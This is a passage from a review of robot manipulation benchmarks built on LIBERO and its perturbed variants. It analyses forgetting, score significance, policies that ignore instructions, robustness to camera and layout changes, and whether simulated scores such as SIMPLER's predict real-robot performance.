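Pretrained models may also retain more than their scores suggest. After π0 had learned a further task, Huihan Liu and colleagues took the part of it that processes images and language and retrained on the previous task. It regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed 33% on Goal and more than the original number on the other three suites. This recovery requires retraining on the old demonstrations, and until then the robot will still fail at the old task.

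### Does sequential fine-tuning still lead on forward transfer?

The newer studies can't settle this directly, because they use the same term for different quantities.

| Source | What "forward transfer" measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average success while learning the task | Nothing |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Average success while learning the task | Learning the task alone |
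| Zhu and colleagues | Score after learning the task | A model trained on that task alone |
| Hu and colleagues | Success just before training on the task | The original model |

The ranking of methods is less consistent under the definitions that include a comparison. On the real arms, sequential fine-tuning and replay gained almost the same amount with one arm (11.6 and 11.4 points), but replay gained more with two (9.6 against 6.4). Much of the one-arm gain probably came from a single task, on which separate training scored only 52 and the final replay model scored 96. In Hu and colleagues' simulated experiments, sequential fine-tuning did better than EWC on Spatial (3.9 points against 1.5), but EWC did better on Object (10.0 against 7.1) and Long (3.0 against 0.5). The 2023 ranking may still hold for learning speed, but it doesn't extend to transfer in general.

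These studies do give better evidence that transfer happens at all. Hu and colleagues' model improved on tasks it had never practised, from 51.5% to 57.1% on Spatial and from 19.6% to 25.4% on Object. The gains are modest, and those tasks closely resemble the ones it practised.

Nearly all the LIBERO scores here come from tests that closely match the demonstrations. Ruiz and colleagues repeated the replay experiment with π0 and again found almost no forgetting, between −0.04 and 0.03. When they tested the same checkpoints with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting, average forgetting ranged from 0.16 on Long to 0.48 on Object. They used one model and one random seed, but the difference is large. Replaying stored demonstrations had preserved performance mainly under the original recording conditions.

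## LIBERO as a test of pretrained robot models, and its perturbed versions

In most papers that report a LIBERO score today, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations for the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites and test it on the same 40 tasks, rather than training it on the tasks in sequence. The training set has 2,000 demonstrations, 50 for each task. A full test usually has 2,000 rollouts, also 50 for each task.

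The 2023 LIBERO paper used multitask training only as a side comparison, and its best network overall reached 48% on the Long suite. The best models now exceed 98% on that suite. These models learn all the tasks together, so their scores don't measure forgetting or whether learning one task helped with the next.

### Testing on the training tasks

The overlap between training and test is almost complete. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task by its instruction $l$, its visual setting $\mathcal{W}$ (background, textures and lighting), its objects $\mathcal{O}$, their starting layout $R_0$ and the rule $G$ that decides success. If primes mark the test version, a standard LIBERO test has

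$$l'=l,\quad \mathcal{W}'=\mathcal{W},\quad \mathcal{O}'=\mathcal{O},\quad G'=G,\quad R_0'\approx R_0$$

The test scenes differ from the demonstrations only in their starting layout, by amounts too small to notice in an image, so this is an in-distribution test. A policy could do well by recognising which task a scene belongs to and repeating the demonstrated motion with small corrections. Learning 40 tasks reliably from 50 demonstrations each is still useful, but it is a different ability from coping with change.

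The test also seems to need little visual detail. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *See What Matters*, fine-tuned π0.5 to use only 4 visual tokens (units of image information) per camera image instead of 256. It still succeeded on 96.7% of attempts, the same as the full model. The drop from 256 tokens to 4 somewhat overstates the loss of information, because each token comes from an encoder that has already processed the whole image.

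### Which differences between scores mean anything?

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, list LIBERO scores for 19 models, all between 96.9% and 99.4%. Their own model, Microsoft's CogACT2, has the highest score at 99.4%, followed by OpenWAM-α at 99.3%, UniWAM at 99.2% and Qwen-RobotManip at 99.1%.

Some models score highly without pretraining on robot data. SimVLA, which has only half a billion parameters, and 4D-WAM both reached 98.6%, and Cosmos Policy reached 98.5%. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.2% starting from an ordinary vision-language model. π0.5 scored 96.9% with extensive robot pretraining. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that robot pretraining has helped.

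Many of the differences are also small enough to be chance. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the rate measured over $n$ independent rollouts is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a policy with a 95% success rate, the standard error is about 1 percentage point over the 500 rollouts of a single suite, and half a point over all 2,000. The standard error of the difference between two such policies is 1.4 times as large, so they must differ by about 2.7 points on one suite, or 1.4 points over all four, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

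The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, to about 0.2 points for a 99% score over 2,000 rollouts. The top four models are still too close to rank, since only 0.3 points separate them. CogACT2's lead of 0.8 points over the models at 98.6% is probably real, partly because its score averages five test runs. Those runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, close to the 0.17 that the formula gives.

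Comparing many models makes luck more important. If all 19 had a true success rate of 98.5%, the best would typically score about 99.0% and the worst about 98.0%. The actual spread is wider, so the models do differ, but a new record of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of progress. The formula also does not include variation between training runs of the same model, which repeated tests of one trained model cannot measure.

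### LIBERO-PRO: moved objects and changed tasks

Zhou and colleagues began with simple changes to individual tasks. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters such as "fdsgfdsgsd", it still fetched the salad dressing.

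The random-letter instructions are the hardest case to interpret because they have no correct response. A robot that carries on with its usual task has not clearly made a mistake, and the result shows only that the policy did not need the instruction. Grasping at an empty spot is better evidence of a fault, because the camera images show that nothing is there.

They also moved the target object by varying distances. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and success for π0.5 did so at about 0.4. If these units are the simulator's metres, the distances are 20 and 40 centimetres, far more than the few centimetres of variation in the demonstrations. The test would then measure whether a model can find objects in new places, rather than whether it tolerates small errors.

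In another test, the model could do two learned tasks separately, putting a bowl on a stove and turning on the stove, but it failed when a single instruction combined them. CompoSuite does not test this kind of composition, in which tasks are carried out in sequence.

The full benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. A changed task might have a different target or action, but one the model saw in training. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that models scoring above 90% on LIBERO fall to 0%. These drops came from changes to positions and tasks, and even then there were exceptions. On the Goal suite with changed positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% but π0.5 scored 38%.

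Liang and colleagues' later table gives averages for π0.5 over the suites:

| Change | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 95.5% |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 85.4% |
| Object's position | 28.2% |
| Task | 25.3% |

A policy that recognises a scene and repeats a motion would be expected to produce this pattern. The memorised motion is still correct when a bottle is recoloured or the instruction is reworded, but it is wrong when the bottle is moved or the instruction names a different target. High scores on the easy changes are therefore weak evidence that the policy understands objects or language. Zhou and colleagues make this point themselves, although their introduction also claims that models are severely sensitive to rewording. The 95.5% does not support that claim for π0.5.

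### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a much larger test from the same 40 tasks. They changed one of seven factors at a time:

- the position, angle or distance of the main camera
- the starting pose of the robot arm
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the background and table textures
- the image quality, using blur and fog
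- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target.

LIBERO-Plus generated 14,000 test tasks, removed those that all or nearly all of its baseline models solved, and kept 10,030 after balancing the rest. This filtering makes the final benchmark somewhat harder than a random sample of the generated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, averaged about 73% over the seven perturbation factors before filtering and scored 69.6% on the final benchmark.

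The table gives success rates from the tests before filtering, in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot start | Instruction | Light | Background | Image quality | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
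| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |

Changes to the camera's position and the robot's starting state lowered performance the most. Some of the changes are large, although the abstract describes them as modest. The camera can end up twice as far away or move up to 75 degrees around the scene. A person steering the arm from such a view would also need time to adjust.

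π0 and π0-FAST show how much the standard score can hide. π0 did almost nine points better on the unchanged tasks, but π0-FAST did about 50 points better when the camera moved.

Much of OpenVLA-OFT's resistance to camera changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the test does not alter. Without the wrist camera, the model's success rate when the main camera was moved fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. A different training scheme is unlikely to explain the drop, because a version with the wrist camera that was trained on all four suites together scored 57.9%.

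In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded on 43% to 67% of attempts. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero. These policies use vision, but many can manage with only a close-up of the gripper and whatever is beneath it. A wrist camera didn't help with every change. The version without one did slightly better with new starting poses.

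Splitting the layout changes into two kinds gave a result similar to LIBERO-PRO's. Adding irrelevant objects lowered several models' performance only slightly, while moving the target lowered it much more.

### When two things change at once

A real kitchen may change in several ways together, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, recording success over 2,000 trials. Let $s_{00}$ be its success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ its rate with both. They divide each rate by the sum of all four, $T$, and treat the results as probabilities. Their measure of interaction is the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts, which simplifies to

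$$\Delta=\frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}-s_{10}\,s_{01}}{T^2}$$

This is zero when $s_{11}=s_{10}\,s_{01}/s_{00}$. The changes then do not interact, in the sense that moving the camera cuts success by the same proportion whether or not the layout has changed.

If the camera and layout changes did not interact, the expected rate under both, based on the table above, would be $0.597\times0.771/0.971$, or about 47%. But the paired test used narrower versions of both changes, on which the model scored 57.3% and 71.8% separately. The expected rate for these versions is about 42%, and the measured rate was 36%.

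The measured rate was below the no-interaction figure for all 15 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. Multiplying the separate effects still gives a decent first estimate, because the shortfall of six points for camera and layout is small compared with the 40 points lost to the camera change alone. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable" is therefore stronger than the numbers support.

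Whether the combination is worse than expected also depends on how the expected loss is defined. If the separate losses of 40 and 25 points added up, success would fall to 32%, so by that standard the two changes together do slightly less damage than expected. Success rates still fall quickly as changes accumulate. With a new camera position and a new starting pose, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on only 19% of attempts.

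### Following the scene instead of the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score less than most other changes did. Fei and colleagues suspected that the model was not using the instruction, so they left it blank. Performance on the Object suite barely changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite.

It would be surprising if success did not drop on Goal, because all ten Goal tasks start from the same scene and a policy without an instruction cannot know which one to perform. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that fits this reasoning better. They replaced the instruction with an unrelated random sentence and measured success on the original task. With the correct instruction, every model succeeded on 92% to 100% of attempts in every suite.

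| Model, given a random sentence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 53.2% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 59.6% |
| FastWAM | 37.4% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 75.2% | 49.2% | 12.0% | 79.8% |

The Goal scores are close to the 10% that a policy would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random. In the other suites, the scene is usually enough to identify the task, and the models often succeeded without a useful instruction. Language still had some effect, since a random sentence lowered their scores on those suites by 13 to 61 points.

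A more direct test is to change the instruction to name another object already in the scene. When Fei and colleagues did this on the Object suite, success fell almost to zero. For example, when the instruction was to fetch the butter, OpenVLA-OFT picked up the alphabet soup it had learned to fetch in that scene.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with four models. The new targets were visible and within reach, and all of them appeared in the training data.

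| Model | Went for the named object | Went for the old target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |

The robots still handled objects skilfully but picked the wrong one, and π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did the same on real robots. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future video frames, but this did not solve the problem.

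In one sense this is a failure of compositional generalisation. The scene and the object's name are both familiar, but training never paired them. Every demonstration in a given Object scene has the same target, so a model can use the scene as a shortcut, much as Xing and colleagues' robot used the camera position.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the instruction inside the models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the newly named target with high accuracy, even though the robot usually went for the old one. The researchers also converted the activity at intermediate layers into provisional actions. For instruction $q$, they measured how far these actions moved from those under the original instruction:

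$$D_q=\frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert \hat{\mathbf a}_q-\hat{\mathbf a}_{\text{orig}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf a}$ is the list of provisional actions and $d$ is its length. Random sentences generally changed the actions most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene. A new instruction therefore alters the models' provisional actions a little, but usually not enough to change the target.

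The words contributed little to the actions compared with the images, and the part of the network that processes the new target's name could stay focused on the old object. Fine-tuning also shifted the models' internal activity from grouping situations by object to grouping them by scene. These findings are good evidence of where the problem lies but weaker evidence of its cause, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

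### LIBERO-MOR: faults along the whole control loop

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to faults that might occur when a robot is in use, including dropped commands and noisy joint sensors. They tested seven models with 22 perturbations at three strengths, running each setting on 40 tasks with five random seeds. Each model therefore had 13,200 perturbed rollouts, plus 200 unperturbed ones, which makes 93,800 rollouts across the study.

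| Model | Unperturbed | Perturbed | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that perturbation changes the models' ranking. CogACT, the 2024 predecessor of CogACT2, moves past GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA, while the other models keep their relative order. But CogACT's one-point deficit without perturbation amounts to only two of 200 rollouts, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the deficit could be chance. Its one-point lead over GR00T N1.7 under perturbation could also be chance, but its lead of almost nine points over AVA-VLA is much too large for that. The more useful finding is that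 two models with practically the same LIBERO score can differ a lot in robustness.

The unperturbed scores also depend heavily on the test procedure. UniVLA scored 79.0% in Chen and colleagues' test but 95.2% in Fei and colleagues' test, a far larger difference than sampling error can explain. Chen and colleagues gave every model at most 220 steps per attempt and the same interval between new plans, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

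Models kept an average of 33% of their unperturbed success rate when part of the camera image was covered, which was the most damaging perturbation. They kept 39% when the reported position of the gripper had errors, and 78% when the scene contained irrelevant objects, which was the least damaging. Ten of the 22 perturbations affect vision and only two affect the physical scene, so the overall score depends heavily on how well a model performs with poor images.

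Average scores hide some specific weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues added one distracting clause to the correct instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2% of their success, while the other five models kept 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT can succeed without an instruction in many scenes, but it doesn't simply ignore language. An unusual instruction can disrupt the robot's movements even when an ordinary one doesn't determine its target.

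The strength of a perturbation mattered more for some models than others. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its success at the mildest setting, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three. It is odd that its loss of about a third didn't grow when the blur tripled. Something besides the blur might have differed between the unperturbed and perturbed runs, in which case the benchmark would overstate the harm from mild faults.

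### Scores at the end of 2026

The best results on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. In 2025 the top score without perturbed training data was OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. By June 2026, Lee, Kang and Kuo had reported 83.0% in *TBD-VLA*. Liang and colleagues list CogACT2 at 94.6%, InternW0-Δ at 92.8% and UniWAM at 92.6%. The best score on tasks where the robot's starting state is changed rose from 46.2% to 93.0%.

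The next table, also from Liang and colleagues, compares some recent models on three tests. All the models were fine-tuned only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. "Robot pretraining" means training on robot or similar action data before fine-tuning.

| Model | Robot pretraining | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO, positions | LIBERO-PRO, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT2 | Yes | 99.4% | 94.6% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
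| OpenWAM-α | Yes | 99.3% | 69.2% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
| 4D-WAM | No | 98.6% | 71.0% | 3.1% | 20.3% |
| SimVLA | No | 98.6% | – | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Flex-π | Yes | 98.5% | 88.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | No | 98.5% | 82.2% | 0.9% | 22.9% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 96.9% | 84.4% | 28.2% | 25.3% |

OpenWAM-α and CogACT2 are level on LIBERO but 25 points apart on LIBERO-Plus. Across the twelve models in the full comparison with scores on both tests, the correlation is only about 0.15. These models' LIBERO scores span less than three points, so including weak models such as the original OpenVLA would strengthen the correlation. Someone choosing among current models, though, can learn almost nothing about LIBERO-Plus performance from the standard LIBERO score.

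LIBERO-PRO is far from solved. CogACT2 averages 63.2% on it, with almost 99% on reworded instructions and 88% on altered objects, but only about a third each on changed positions and changed tasks. Quoting only the average hides the low scores on these last two changes, which first exposed the problem. Liang and colleagues also left out changes to the surroundings, which they describe as unstable.

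### Are the models at fault, or the fine-tuning data?

One objection to these suites is that the poor scores result from narrow training data rather than from the models themselves. If every demonstration uses one camera position and one target per scene, a policy can fit the training data without learning anything more general. The scores would then show only that 50 near-identical demonstrations do not teach a policy to generalise.

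This is partly right. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its score with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the same network could evidently handle new views after training on some. Jiang and colleagues found a shift from grouping by object to grouping by scene, which also suggests that narrow fine-tuning displaced something more useful from pretraining.

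But the data can't be the whole explanation, because models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations have LIBERO-Plus totals ranging from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 94.6% for CogACT2. Something about the models or their earlier training therefore affects what they learn from narrow data. Robot pretraining alone doesn't explain the differences, since Cosmos Policy, which had no robot pretraining, scored 13 points higher than OpenWAM-α.

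Network design can also affect success rates. Wei and colleagues added a second image encoder to a basic model and trained it on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 76.0% to 89.4% on Long but fell from 86.0% to 69.2% on Goal, where the images do not reveal the task. Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra visual detail encouraged shortcuts. Their full design, which has the same extra encoder but first predicts a rough direction of movement and then refines it, reached 98.0% on Goal.

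Liang and colleagues found a smaller effect from changing how a trained model chooses its actions. CogACT2 can compare its predictions with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, which gives the instruction more influence. This raised its score from 93.8% to 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and from 61.8% to 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO.

The suites therefore measure a model and its fine-tuning data together. This makes them poorly suited to judging a network design, but the results are close to what a laboratory needs to know if it plans to adapt a pretrained model with a few dozen demonstrations per task. Judging the model alone fairly would require fine-tuning every candidate on several datasets, from narrow to varied.

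### Will the perturbed suites be overfitted next?

If developers train on the kinds of change that a suite contains, a high score will again mean that the test resembles the training data. Fei and colleagues generated their varied demonstrations with the same program as the test. They avoided exact overlap, but the camera angles differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The demonstrations included no changed starting poses, and success on tests with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

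Wei and colleagues trained Libra-VLA both ways, which gives a useful comparison.

| LIBERO-Plus factor | Standard demonstrations | Perturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 68.9% | 94.5% |
| Image quality | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Background | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Light | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| Layout | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| Robot start | 48.8% | 41.8% |
| Instruction | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| Total | 79.5% | 82.3% |

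The total rose by less than three points, because large gains on cameras and image quality came with losses elsewhere. The model got worse at following reworded instructions even though Fei and colleagues' perturbed data includes some. A developer who looked only at the total would think the model had become more robust in general.

Results from different laboratories are also hard to combine. Wei and colleagues report a score of 75.7% for π0.5 after training it on perturbed data, while Liang and colleagues list 84.4% without any such data. Training on perturbed data is unlikely to have lowered the score that much, so differences in how the laboratories trained or tested the model probably explain much of the gap.

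The current leaders passed 90% without perturbed demonstrations, so direct training on the test's changes can't explain their scores, but they may still be fitted to the test in subtler ways. CogACT2's headline results use the version that did best on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, and comparing versions this way uses the test for development. CogACT2's pretraining also included thousands of hours of simulated demonstrations, many with the Franka Panda arm that LIBERO uses, so some changes that don't appear in the 2,000 fine-tuning demonstrations may be familiar from pretraining.

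Four models have scores on both LIBERO-Plus and the later LIBERO-MOR, and they rank in the same order on both: π0.5, TBD-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA. This is some evidence that results hold up under a different set of changes, although four models are few and the two suites share their tasks and several types of perturbation.

CogACT2 scores 90.2% on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, which include moved targets, but 32.7% when LIBERO-PRO moves objects. The two suites choose new positions by different rules, and LIBERO-PRO also changes where objects stand relative to each other. A developer who tested only on LIBERO-Plus would conclude that the model handles moved objects well.

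## Do simulated scores predict performance on real robots?

CompoSuite, LIBERO and the perturbed versions of LIBERO all run in simulators. Their scores might predict three things about a real robot: a policy's success rate, such as 70% in a particular kitchen; how several policies rank, even if the predicted success rates are all wrong; or which changes, such as a moved camera or a new tablecloth, will hurt a policy most. Someone deciding whether a robot is good enough to buy needs the success rate, but a researcher choosing between two training methods only needs the ranking.

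Researchers use simulators because real trials are slow and hard to repeat. If each attempt took a minute, including resetting the scene, one robot would need about 33 hours for the 2,000 rollouts of a standard LIBERO test. Chen and colleagues' 93,800 rollouts would take more than two months of continuous running. A simulator can also start every policy from exactly the same scene, and a bad policy can't damage any equipment. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that operators stopped a real test of one policy after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot.

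Researchers tend to run few trials on real robots. Li and colleagues tested each policy 24 times on some tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. Real trials also depend on one laboratory's table, lighting and robot, which other teams can't reproduce exactly.

Simulated scores can also change with the test settings and the simulator version. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that π0 succeeded on 71.2% of LIBERO attempts when it replanned every five steps, and on 65.9% when it carried out all 50 planned actions before replanning. A newer version of LIBERO's physics simulator barely affected most tasks, but it changed the starting scene of one, and π0's successes on that task rose from 11 to 37 out of 50.

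### Correlation and rank violation

Suppose $N$ policies have real success rates $R_1,\dots,R_N$ and simulated success rates $S_1,\dots,S_N$, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the policies' simulated and real scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out two drawbacks of this measure. Even if a simulator ranks every policy correctly, $r$ can be below 1 because the relationship may be curved. And when all the policies perform about equally well on the real robot, small random errors can change $r$ drastically.

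They therefore added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it finds every other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real-world gap among those pairs. It then averages these gaps over all the policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two policies rank in a different order in simulation than on the real robot, and 0 if the order is the same. Lower values are better.

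Three policies might have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and simulated rates of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.2. The correlation is high, at about 0.86, but the simulator ranks the top two policies in the wrong order. Anyone who relied on it would choose a policy that succeeds 60% of the time over one that succeeds 80% of the time. The rank violation is 0.2 for each of these two policies and 0 for the third, for an average of about 0.13.

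Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates match real ones, since adding 0.3 to every simulated score in the example would leave both unchanged. Rank violation also gives little weight to ordering errors among policies that perform similarly on the real robot. If their real success rates are all within five percentage points of each other, it can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator reverses the whole order.

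### SIMPLER: matching a simulator to one robot

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two widely used real-robot setups. Unlike LIBERO, it tests policies trained on real demonstrations. The copies are meant to match the real scenes only closely enough for simulated and real scores to agree.

To make the simulated robot move like the real one, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the real gripper's path. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce this error. Before the adjustment, the simulated gripper missed the can when they replayed a demonstration of picking up a Coke can.

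To match the images, Li and colleagues placed a photo of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, copied the surfaces of real objects onto the simulated ones, and adjusted the colour of the arm. These steps worked only in combination. In a test with drawers, using all of them lowered rank violation from 0.087 to 0.050, but using the real background and a matched drawer with an unmatched arm raised it to 0.142. They suspect that an inconsistent image can disrupt a policy more than a fully artificial one.

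The main comparison used six policies. Three are versions of Google's RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. The others are RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base, which were trained on data pooled from many laboratories. The table shows success rates on two of the tasks. Each policy made 75 real attempts at the can task and 60 at moving one object near another.

| Policy | Pick up can, real | Pick up can, simulated | Move near, real | Move near, simulated |
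|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The simulated scores predict real success rates poorly. They differ from the real scores by 14 percentage points on average and are usually too low. Octo-Base, for example, scored 35.0% on the real robot but 4.2% in simulation.

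The ranking is much better. Averaged over these two tasks and a drawer task, the correlation was 0.92 and the rank violation 0.056. A common shortcut is to compare policies by how closely their predicted actions match recorded ones, without running the policies. This method gave a correlation of only 0.31 and a rank violation of 0.375.

But much of the correlation comes from the large gap between good policies and very bad ones. For the can, the correlation is 0.98 over all six policies but only 0.62 over the best four. The simulator ranked the best three in exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −0.93. That reversal may come from noise in the real-robot scores, since those three policies are within seven points of each other on the real robot and 75 attempts each are too few to rank them reliably. These results support using SIMPLER to weed out bad policies, but they don't show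 that it can identify the better of two good ones.

The evidence from the second robot is more limited, with three policies and 24 real attempts per policy for most tasks. On stacking blocks, the correlation was 1.00, but two of the policies never succeeded in either setting. The third succeeded in 3 of 24 real attempts and about 4% of simulated ones, and any other nonzero success rates would have given the same correlation.

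SIMPLER is also limited by its photographic background, which works only with a fixed camera. This matters more now than in 2024 because most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist.

### Do the same changes cause trouble?

Li and colleagues also tested whether SIMPLER shows which changes a policy is sensitive to. They used two versions of RT-1, one trained with data augmentation, and compared the simulated results with real ones from an earlier study by Xie and colleagues. The figures are percentage-point changes in success rate.

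| Change | No augmentation, simulated | No augmentation, real | Augmentation, simulated | Augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Irrelevant objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table surface | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

Moving the camera was the most damaging change in all four columns, and the correlations between simulated and real results were 0.83 and 0.97. The other four changes alone give correlations of about 0.99 and 0.82, so the agreement doesn't depend only on the camera. But a new table surface affected the policy without augmentation much less in simulation than on the real robot.

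The simulated figures count gains and losses alike, so some of the smaller ones are hard to interpret. For example, brighter lighting raised one policy's simulated success on the "move near" task from 46.7% to 60.0%, which counts as sensitivity to lighting. A developer worried about failures needs to know whether success rose or fell, as well as by how much.

In a more convincing test, Li and colleagues used simulated results to predict what would happen on a real robot. Octo-Base's success in the simulator depended heavily on the colour and texture of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X's was steadier. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero and RT-1-X's from 76.0% to 52.0%. RT-1-X kept about two thirds of its success and Octo-Base kept none, which is consistent with the prediction, although their losses in percentage points were similar.

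In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied perturbations on a larger scale, with 20 simulated tasks and 14 kinds of change. They recreated four of the tasks on a real arm using 3D-printed objects. They trained one policy in the simulator and another of the same design on five real demonstrations per task. They then tested the first in the simulator and the second on the real arm, each with three runs of ten attempts. Without perturbations, the two success rates differed by less than seven percentage points.

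Across runs of the four tasks, the $R^2$ between simulated and real success, calculated separately for each kind of change, averaged 0.614, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.78. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 for seven changes, including table colour, lighting and irrelevant objects, and from 0.46 to 0.52 for object colour, table texture and camera position.

Each $R^2$ compares tasks under the same change, so a high $R^2$ for table colour means that the tasks that are hard with a new table colour in the simulator are also hard with one on the real table. The reason may simply be that some tasks are harder under any conditions, for example fitting a part onto a peg rather than sliding a block. The $R^2$ doesn't show whether a new table colour lowers performance more than moving the camera does, or whether the simulator would rank different policies correctly.

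Pumacay and colleagues compared the effects of individual changes on a real arm and in simulation. Changing the colour of the object being handled cut success on the real arm by 82.6%, and was also among the most damaging changes in the simulator. Changing the object's size did no harm on the real arm. However, they could test only two real versions of each change, and a different pair of colours might have given a different result.

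### RoboArena: many laboratories, one ranking

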